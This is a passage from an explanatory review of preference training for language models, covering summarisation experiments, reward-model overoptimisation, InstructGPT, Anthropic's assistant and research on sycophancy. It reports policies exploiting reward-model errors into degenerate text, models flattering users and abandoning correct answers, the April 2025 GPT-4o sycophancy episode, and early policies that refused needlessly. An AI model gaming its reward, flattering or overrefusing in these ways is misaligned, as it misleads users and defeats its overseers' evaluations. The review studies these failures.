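The size of the advantage is uncertain, because results varied considerably between training runs and repeating the runs with human labels was expensive. On Reddit, the policy trained with 60,000 choices beat the one trained with 15,000 on 79% of posts, but beat the one trained with 30,000 on only 40%. On news, it beat the 15,000-choice policy on 47% of articles and the 30,000-choice policy on 62%. More labels probably do not make summaries worse, so chance must account for much of this variation, and we cannot tell from the experiments how many labels a summariser needs.

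Online collection also made the labels harder to check. Scale AI typically had about 30 minutes to return a choice, and by the time it identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The researchers had expected to need online data, so they required the same fast turnaround in the offline experiments. The comparison therefore does not show how well offline collection would have worked with slower, more careful labelling.

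### How often people agreed

To measure label quality on each task, two of the researchers each answered 100 questions that five labellers had already answered. The table gives the probability that two people picked the same text out of four.

| Pair | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
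| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues give 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers, but the detailed table in their appendix assigns those figures to pairs of labellers. Either way, the labels contained real information, but much less than the researchers' own. Even the researchers, who knew what they were looking for, disagreed with each other on nearly four questions in ten. One summary may be accurate but leave out the main point, while another covers everything but gets a name wrong. Two careful people can rank these differently, and a reward model that gives each text a single number can only represent a compromise between their rankings.

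In the appendix figures for Reddit summaries, labellers agree with each other more often than with the researchers. A habit shared by the labellers would produce this pattern, unlike random carelessness. All the texts in this check came from untuned GPT-2, which seldom copied on Reddit, so a preference for copied sentences can explain only part of the pattern. Because the check included no summaries from the trained policies, it doesn't directly measure how well labellers judged them.

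Collecting more labels would average out labellers' random mistakes, but if the labellers shared a habit, the reward model would only learn it more precisely. Ziegler and colleagues proposed asking labellers to describe a summary's problems or suggest a correction, since two people who disagree about the worst problem may still accept each other's answers as valid. They also recommended collecting labels in large batches between rounds of training, to leave time for quality checks. Stiennon's group did this the following year.

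## Why did the summarisation experiments of 2020 succeed?

When OpenAI returned to summarisation in 2020, Stiennon and colleagues changed the texts, the labellers, the schedule, the size of the models and parts of the algorithm from Ziegler's experiment. People preferred the new policies' summaries to those the posts' authors had written, and the policies had not learned to copy from the posts. Because the team made these changes together, it is hard to tell which mattered.

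### Choosing the posts

Many Reddit users end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon's group started from about 3 million such posts. They removed duplicates, posts longer than 512 tokens, and posts from forums that a general reader could not follow. They also kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, partly to limit the influence of length on people's judgments. This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them about relationships. For reinforcement learning they could use a larger set of 287,790 posts, because this stage of training did not require human-written summaries.

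The researchers avoided training on news, where it is hard to beat a program that copies an article's first three sentences. Their labellers, like Ziegler's, preferred those sentences to the human-written summaries, so the researchers checked whether the labellers were wrong. In 20 of 143 comparisons, labellers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of those 20 human summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information not in the article. The summaries came from the "highlights" on news sites, which often assume the reader has seen the headline. So Ziegler's labellers may have had good reasons to reject the human summaries of news articles.

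### Training the labellers

The researchers hired people through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison. New labellers practised on comparisons that the researchers had already answered. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguities that someone who knew the post might miss. They then marked their preference on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure how often labellers agreed. The researchers also answered labellers' questions in a chat room and dismissed those who did worst.

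By 2020, the labellers had become about as good a guide to a researcher's opinion as another researcher. On one set of summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Chance agreement was 50%, compared with 25% in Ziegler's 2019 experiment, where people chose among four texts, so the two can be roughly compared by how far agreement rose from chance towards 100%. Labellers and researchers got 54% of the way in 2020, up from 17% or 28% in 2019, depending on which of the conflicting figures in Ziegler's paper is right. Agreement between researchers hardly changed on this measure, at 48% in 2019 and 46% in 2020.

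The task remained difficult. Across the whole training set, two labellers agreed 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the group usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. When researchers discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that many disagreements came from details one of them had overlooked.

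### Batches and a separate value network

Stiennon and colleagues collected their labels in large batches, without Ziegler's half-hour deadline. They trained the first reward model on about 10,800 comparisons and the last on all 64,832. The batches mixed human summaries with those of various models, chosen without a systematic plan. More than a fifth of the final comparisons included a summary by a policy already trained against an earlier reward model. The last reward model was therefore trained on some text of the kind it would have to score, although the labelling ended before the final policies began training.

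The models had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters and resembled GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Each policy and each reward model started from a model trained to imitate the filtered Reddit summaries. PPO also needs a value function, which estimates partway through a summary what reward the rest will bring. PPO uses these estimates to calculate whether a token turned out better or worse than expected. Ziegler's group had used one network as both policy and value function, so early corrections to the estimates could damage the policy's ability to write. The 2020 experiments used a separate value network, which started as a copy of the reward model. In a direct comparison, separate networks earned clearly more reward but used more memory.

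### Better than the authors' own summaries

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summary to the Reddit author's in 61% of comparisons, but preferred the summary from an imitation-trained model ten times as large in only 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better still. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries the top score of 7, compared with 23% of the Reddit authors' summaries and 20% of those from an imitation-trained model of the same size.

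The summaries improved most in coverage, meaning how much of the important information they included. In its summary of the beach-date post, the imitation-trained model wrote that the author was going to the beach with a girl he had met a few days earlier and was asking what to bring and do. The policy trained on comparisons also mentioned that this was his first ever date, that they were cycling, and that he was nervous and excited.

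That summary is also longer, and the policies generally wrote close to the upper limit. To separate length from quality, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula much like Bradley and Terry's to their comparisons. Each policy has a quality $q$, and a further term depends on the lengths $\ell$ of the two summaries:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + c\,\log(\ell_A/\ell_B)\big).$$

Setting the last term to zero gives the predicted win rate for summaries of equal length. Suppose $q_A - q_B$ is 0.62, $c$ is 1, and policy A's summaries are 25% longer. The formula then gives A a win rate of 70%, or 65% at equal length. Correcting for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's win rate by a similar amount, about five points, to around 65%. Length accounted for about a third of that policy's lead over the imitation-trained model.

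The policies did not win by copying either. The researchers measured the share of a summary's word pairs that appeared in the same order in the post. At 6.7 billion parameters, this share was 49% for the imitation-trained model and 46% for the policy. At the smaller size, it rose slightly, from 49% for the imitation-trained model to 53% for the policy.

### From Reddit to the news

The researchers then tested the same policies on news articles, although they had trained them to summarise only Reddit posts. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

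| Summariser | Average length (characters) | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, imitation on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, imitation on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11B model, imitation on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The policy trained on Reddit comparisons did nearly as well on news articles as a model of the same size trained on news, with summaries just over half as long. It had evidently learned something about good summaries in general. It also came close to the human-written highlights, but that is a modest achievement, because the highlights were often faulty and each article's first three sentences still beat everything else.

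### What the reward model had learned

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, increasing the comparisons from 8,000 to 64,000 adds a little over 3 points, while moving from the smallest model to the largest adds about 11.

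They also checked how often various judges agreed with a labeller about two summaries by the same model.

| Summaries by | Another labeller | 6.7B reward model | ROUGE | Choosing the longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B imitation model, Reddit | 69% | 71% | 58% | 54% |
| 6.7B imitation model, Reddit | 71% | 70% | 57% | 57% |
| 6.7B human-feedback policy, Reddit | 60% | 62% | 50% | 56% |
| 6.7B imitation model, news | 67% | 67% | 55% | 62% |

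The reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did, even on news articles. On summaries by the best policy, ROUGE predicted these choices no better than chance. Labellers also agreed with each other less about these summaries, so each further comparison of this kind would provide less information.

Other tests used altered summaries. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, so that it attributed an action to the wrong person, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. Labellers also made small improvements to existing summaries, and the reward model scored the improved version higher a little over 80% of the time, about as often as people preferred it.

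The reward models made mistakes on some simpler tests. The larger one preferred a post's title written once to the same title written twice only 58% of the time. The researchers also took summaries that people had written of their own posts on a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller model preferred the altered version in about two thirds of cases, probably because so many of its training posts did ask for advice. The larger one did so in only about a quarter of cases.

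### A slight preference for length

The reward models also favoured longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary and made it longer, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 89% of the time, as people did. When an edit improved a summary but made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model only 63% to 66% of the time, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

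The comparisons showed only a slight preference for longer summaries. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, counted a median of 32 tokens for the chosen summaries and 30 for the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose a longer summary scores 0.1 more than a shorter one that is otherwise equally good. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that people choose it 52.5% of the time. The 2020 policies were trained with $\beta = 0.05$. At that setting, the best policy multiplies the longer summary's pre-training-run probability, relative to the shorter one's, by $e^{0.1/0.05} = e^2$, or about 7.4.

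Later researchers have tried to correct for length in the reward itself. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticises earlier corrections for assuming either a linear relation between length and unearned reward or no particular relation, and uses a small extra model to fit the curve. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can redirect the policy towards another, since reward models also favour traits such as agreement with the user and particular styles. It adds that penalising length uniformly can remove useful content. For example, mentioning the bicycles makes a summary longer, but also better for someone giving advice about the date.

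### When more optimisation made summaries worse

The reward model's errors did little harm as long as the policy stayed near its starting point. To find out how far the policy could go, Stiennon and colleagues took an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and trained a series of policies against it with smaller and smaller KL penalties. Lowering the penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the policy's divergence from its starting point from 3.8 to 19. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

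The reference summaries score 0 on average, so by the Bradley–Terry formula a summary with a score of 2 should beat a typical one about 88% of the time. At first, the policies with higher scores did win more often. With further optimisation, the predicted win rate kept rising while the actual one levelled off and then fell. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's judgments, and choosing a policy by score alone would have meant choosing one of the worst in the series.

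The most extreme policy reached a divergence of 250. Since a summary had at most 48 tokens, this is at least 5.2 per token, so the tokens it chose were typically about 180 times as likely under it as under the reference policy. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy in the main results had a divergence of 14, which gives a factor of about 1.3 for a 48-token summary. One Reddit user had written that he was 28 and wanted to learn gymnastics. The extreme policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and went on to ask for help. Summaries of unrelated posts contained the same misspellings, the same strings of question marks and similar pleas. They still conveyed the gist of each post, and the pleas are consistent with the small reward model's tendency to overrate requests for advice.

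Ibarz's frozen reward models had failed in the same way on Atari games. The pattern was easier to study in summaries, because people could judge policies at every stage between slight improvement and nonsense. Other researchers later fitted formulas to such curves.

ROUGE, a hand-written measure, fared worse than a learned reward. Stiennon's group compared it with three reward models using best-of-$N$ sampling, which needs no reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained model writes $N$ summaries of a post, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. A larger $N$ means stronger optimisation, although even the best of 512 has a divergence of only 5.2. The group tried values of $N$ up to 2,048. As $N$ grew, choosing by ROUGE soon stopped improving quality, which peaked well below the level reached with any of the reward models. Over-optimisation still occurs with a learned reward,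 but in these experiments it set in only after much more improvement.

Best-of-$N$ also showed that divergence from the reference policy does not fully measure how far optimisation has gone. At the same average reward, labellers judged best-of-$N$ summaries to be about as good as those from PPO policies, although the PPO policies had diverged more.

### Repeating the experiment

OpenAI released the comparisons, which let others check the results. Huang and colleagues rebuilt the whole procedure with Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size four times with different random seeds. They used a single learning rate for every stage, whereas the original researchers had searched for a good rate for each.

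Larger models again gave better reward models and better policies. Reward model accuracy rose from 63% to 67% to 69% with size, or about 2.2 points per doubling, close to the 1.8 points in the original experiments. The best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the human-written reference summaries nearly 80% of the time, but the judge was GPT-3.5, a language model, so this figure is not comparable with the labellers' 61%. GPT-3.5 is an uncertain substitute for human judges. It agreed with the largest reward model on about 77% of pairs but with the smallest on only about 40%, which is less than chance, even though the smallest predicted human choices better than chance.

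The replication also reproduced the failures. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs ended with divergences of about 50 and 85, and both policies won less than 20% of comparisons. They wrote words without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". With $\beta = 0.05$, a divergence of 85 gives a penalty of 4.25, yet this run ended with a higher reward after the penalty than the successful runs of that size. The penalty was therefore applied as specified, but the errors in the reward model were larger than the penalty. Every run used the same settings, so whether a policy found these errors was a matter of chance.

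Huang and colleagues describe more than 20 implementation details, some of which affect the length of summaries. Programmers often use the same token to mark the end of a text and to pad shorter texts to a common size. If training ignores the padding, the model never learns to stop, and its summaries run too long. The original code probably also gave a fixed reward of −1 to any summary that did not end within the limit. Even with these precautions, PPO policies wrote longer summaries than imitation-trained models. They still won more often when the researchers compared summaries of similar length, so length again explained only part of their advantage.

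In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), human judges preferred summaries from a policy trained on human comparisons to those from an imitation-trained model 73% of the time, and to the Reddit posters' own summaries 80% of the time. A policy trained on a language model's comparisons did almost as well, with 71% and 79%, and the two policies tied when compared directly. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the imitation-trained model, which may have influenced the judges.

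### Which change made the difference?

The number of labels can hardly explain the improvement on 2019. Ziegler's group had used up to 60,000 choices, each among four texts, while Stiennon's group used 64,832 choices between two. Model size helped, but even the smaller policy of 2020, which was less than twice as large as the GPT-2 model of 2019, wrote summaries that people preferred to those written by Reddit users.

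The better labels are a more likely explanation. Ziegler's labellers had favoured sentences copied from Reddit posts, but in 2020 labellers gave low ratings to summaries that merely copied. The copied text was much the same in both cases, so the difference in ratings must have come from the labellers or their instructions.

However, better labels may not be why the 2020 policies copied so little. Those policies all started from imitation-trained models, and Ziegler's policy had also copied little on Reddit when it started from such a model, even with the old labels. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the starting model, someone would have to train the new models on the old labels, which nobody seems to have done.

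Stiennon and colleagues tried cleaning the labels further, but leaving out answers that labellers were unsure of made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers brought no improvement. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) examined this using pairs from the released data that several people had judged. On one pair, about a road trip, 22 labellers split evenly. On another, about dating a married man, all 22 chose the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 comparisons. They then measured how well each model's scores matched experts' rankings of news summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

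| Comparisons used for training | Factual consistency | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.29 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| A spread of agreement levels | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Random selection | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Training on the set with a spread of agreement levels also gave the most accurate predictions of unseen human choices, and training on the low-agreement set gave the least accurate. Pairs on which everyone agrees often differ obviously, so the reward model learns little from them about finer differences. The choice of pairs also affects which qualities the reward model learns, and a project that keeps only unanimous comparisons may get a summariser that is accurate but poorly organised.

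The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a fair comparison with imitation. The 2020 paper compares policies trained on carefully collected human judgments with models trained on summaries written by ordinary Reddit users. A fair test would have had the same labellers spend the same time writing good summaries for a model to imitate, which Stiennon and colleagues say was too expensive. The comparisons had already taken thousands of hours of labelling, and training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days. Their results show that this pipeline beat imitation of ordinary Reddit summaries, but they don't show that comparisons are a better use of a labeller's time than demonstrations.

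Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, came closer to a fair test. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on a fixed number of examples, up to 20,000, and varied the split between demonstrations and comparisons. Demonstrations alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples, but a mix of mostly comparisons worked best with more. On summarisation, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations. This supports the choice made in 2020, but the demonstrations were again Reddit users' own summaries, and the researchers used DPO instead of reinforcement learning. They also assumed that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same, though writing a good summary probably takes longer than choosing between two.

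Written critiques, like comparisons, are an alternative to demonstrations. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote critiques of 100 summaries and had a language model revise each summary in response. They then trained a 175-billion-parameter model to imitate the revisions. People preferred its summaries to the Reddit authors' 51% of the time, compared with 44% when it was trained on the unrevised summaries. With only 100 test posts, that difference is within the margin of error. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which wrote and revised the summaries, had already been trained on human feedback, so the method relied on more human feedback than the 100 critiques.

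### The dataset today

The Reddit comparisons have become a standard test for new ways of learning from preferences, including DPO. Huang and colleagues say the data is appealing because the texts are short, which makes training fast, and because a bad summary usually has a recognisable fault, such as an invented fact or a missing point. The released training set contains 92,858 comparisons, more than the 64,832 in the original paper. The validation set is much more varied, with summaries from 241 pairings of sources, compared with 47 in the training set. A reward model can therefore do well on one batch and close to chance on another, and the accuracy of the smallest one in the replication ranged from 51% to 77%.

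Language models have largely replaced people as judges. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare summaries and counts any that exceed a length limit as a loss, so that a policy cannot win just by writing more. The same paper found that training does not always lengthen answers. On two other datasets, both of general instructions, one model's answers grew by 3% after training on one and shrank by 3% after training on the other.

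## Did the results carry over to general-purpose assistants?

In early 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published experiments that applied preference training to a wider range of requests than summarising posts. People ask an assistant for stories, code, advice and facts, and they often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, whereas anyone who reads a post can check a summary of it.

### InstructGPT

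GPT-3 had learned to continue web pages rather than do what a user asks. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages, with help from about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test.

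1. GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers that labellers had written. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings.
3. PPO trained the imitation model against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts.

Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from each prompt together prevented the overfitting.

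Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred InstructGPT in about 73% of comparisons with a model of the same size that had only imitated demonstrations. Unlike in the summarisation experiments, the imitation model had learned from the labellers' own demonstrations. But InstructGPT had learned from the same demonstrations and also from the rankings, so the result doesn't show whether the labellers' time would have been better spent writing more demonstrations.

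The evidence on truthfulness is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But in their results they call the improvement small but significant, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The gain was clearer on tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, with InstructGPT inventing information in 21% of answers and GPT-3 in 41%.

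When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two models were about equally toxic, and when instructed to write toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered theories that it attributed to unnamed experts. The researchers suspect this happened because too few training prompts contained false premises.

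Preference training also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax. To reduce it, they mixed PPO with more of GPT-3's original training. The policy maximised the usual penalised reward plus an extra term,

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi(z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a passage from the original training text and $\gamma$ sets how much the term counts. The extra term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. This reduced the losses on every test and hardly changed labellers' preferences, although the model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. A larger KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably without fully restoring the reading scores.

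### A helpful and harmless assistant

Anthropic's researchers controlled their labellers less closely. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and pick one of two replies at each turn. The workers decided for themselves what counted as helpful. The researchers selected workers for how well they wrote rather than how often they agreed with the researchers, and the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% for Stiennon's labellers and researchers.

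Crowdworkers nevertheless preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues advise interpreting this result with caution. Their two largest models also improved on most standard tests when given no examples, while the smaller ones got worse. Size alone can't explain why Anthropic's large models avoided this alignment tax, since the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model showed it too.

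For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke bad replies and picked the more harmful one from each pair. This taught the reward model what to avoid but gave it few examples of thoughtful replies to dangerous requests, so a simple refusal was enough for a good score. Early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly fixed this.

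### Reward and distance from the starting point

Bai and colleagues used a KL penalty coefficient of only 0.001, a fiftieth of the value in the summarisation experiments, and suspected they might not need the penalty at all. For much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so doubling the gain in reward meant roughly quadrupling the divergence.

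An example shows why this might happen. Suppose the starting policy picks each of two answers half the time, and the better one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. Raising the better answer's probability to 0.55 increases the average reward by 0.05, with a divergence of 0.005. Raising it to 0.60 instead increases the average reward by 0.10, with a divergence of 0.020. Near the starting policy, the increase in reward is proportional to the size of the change, while the divergence is proportional to its square. Bai and colleagues infer that most of their training stayed in the region where this approximation holds.

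The reward in this relation is the reward model's score, which can be wrong. To look for overoptimisation without collecting more labels, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one and scored it with both. The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. With larger reward models, the scores agreed for longer. The test can miss some errors because two reward models trained on similar data may share them.

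### Fresh comparisons every week

The reward model was least reliable for the best replies, so Bai and colleagues collected more comparisons of such replies. For about five weeks, they retrained their reward models and policies roughly weekly and had crowdworkers chat with the new policies. The last reward model predicted workers' choices 74% of the time on data from the earliest models, but only 67% of the time on data from the newest policies, where both replies in a comparison were usually good.

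To test whether fresh data helped, the researchers trained two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first used only comparisons of the earliest model's replies. The second used an even mixture of comparisons from three sources: the earliest model's replies, replies that an early reward model had picked from several candidates, and replies from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

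This is better evidence for collecting data during training than Ziegler's noisy comparison of online and offline labels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weekly retraining, because a third of the mixture came from the selected replies. Bai and colleagues also think the workers probably got better as the project went on, so the newer labels may have been more accurate.

### What approval rewards besides quality

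The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts. Workers often preferred replies with broken web links. The reward models made similar mistakes. In one test, they scored a fluent but inaccurate explanation of American presidential elections far above an honest admission of ignorance.

People may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. All five praised a text more when the user claimed to like it. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when users questioned its answers.

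Sharma and colleagues tested whether people's choices encouraged this. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They fitted a formula that predicts the worker's choice from a weighted sum of these features. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of a worker's choice.

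The effect was modest, however. All else equal, no single feature changed a reply's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Workers also favoured truthful replies. Optimising replies against the reward model used for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference makes a policy more sycophantic. As with the slight preference for longer summaries, a small difference in reward can have a large effect. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time. If every answer that agrees has a reward 0.2 higher than every answer that corrects the user, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ agrees 65% of the time. When rewards vary within each group, agreement increases exactly when

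$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{agrees}\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{corrects}\big],$$

with both averages taken over the reference policy's answers.

Whether the best policy agrees more or less often than before training can depend on $\beta$. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0.3, while 90% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 10% have a reward of 1. Correcting answers have a higher average reward, and at $\beta = 1$ the best policy agrees less often than before. At $\beta = 0.1$, it favors the rare answers with a reward of 1 so strongly that it agrees more often.

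Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on prompts containing a false belief. On about 30% to 40% of these prompts, answers that agreed with the belief had a higher average reward than those that didn't. Selecting the highest-reward answer from $N$ candidates made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The tests therefore support the link between a biased reward and a policy's behaviour. They are weaker evidence that human labels caused the bias, because the researchers measured finished reward models and not the labellers' choices.

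Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. They have not tested this, but chatbot users who give thumbs-up ratings are judging answers to their own prompts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, supported their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

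OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

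Before release, the update generally did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company trusted the users' reactions and released the update.

This account comes from the company responsible, which calls it an early assessment. It omits the weights of the reward signals and the identity of the main signal, and it includes no experiment that removed only the user ratings. The episode supports the idea that users' approval can reward sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It also provides little evidence about paid labellers, whose judgments may have been part of the signal that limited sycophancy.

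### Does sycophancy start earlier in training?

If preference training were the main cause, models should become much more sycophantic at that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three model families whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. They measured sycophancy by how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure, agreed with the user's stated opinion, or protected the user's self-image instead of giving frank advice.

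| Behaviour | Model | Before fine-tuning | After imitation | After preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
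| Protects self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Imitation training had a much larger effect on the protection of users' self-image. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose most in its last stage of training, which came after preference training and used tasks with rewards that a program can check.

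These results make it unlikely that preference training was the main source of sycophancy in these three families. Human preferences could still have contributed indirectly, because developers often use existing models' answers as demonstrations. If preference training had made those models sycophantic, a new model could learn sycophancy by imitating them. The families also learned from preferences with DPO or a related method, so the table doesn't directly test the effect of optimising a reward model with PPO. An average near zero is also compatible with Shapira's finding that optimisation increases sycophancy on some prompts and reduces it on others.

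Part of the dispute is about measurement. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out that a confident model may keep its answer even when a user's suggestion strongly influences it. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 and a wrong one 0.10, a gap of 2.1 on the natural log scale. The user then suggests the wrong answer, and the probabilities become 0.50 and 0.40. The gap shrinks to 0.2, but the model still picks the right answer, so counting changed answers would show no effect.

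Yao and colleagues measured this change in 13 versions of models from five families. Even before fine-tuning, every model deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But models rarely gave up an answer after a bare objection ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right.") before fine-tuning. Every fine-tuned version did so more often, including the two that had only learned by imitation.

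This seems to contradict the first rows of the table, where models gave up correct answers most often before fine-tuning. But Yang's group used increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with citations, and had another model judge free-form replies, while Yao's group used multiple-choice questions and an objection with no reason given. Models that have not been trained to hold a conversation may respond very differently to the two tests.

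### What part human comparisons still play

Some rewards now involve no human judgment of the answer. For example, a program may compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run tests on code. Shapira and colleagues note that if such a reward favours wrong answers, the checker is faulty, whereas a learned reward that favours agreement may be reproducing what people chose.

When no program can check an answer, a language model can compare answers in place of a human labeller. In the summarisation experiments, machine comparisons worked almost as well as human ones. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for machine feedback based on explicit rules, because such feedback could avoid labellers' biases. Yao's results give some reason for caution, because models defer to claims before preference training, and a model acting as judge could do the same.

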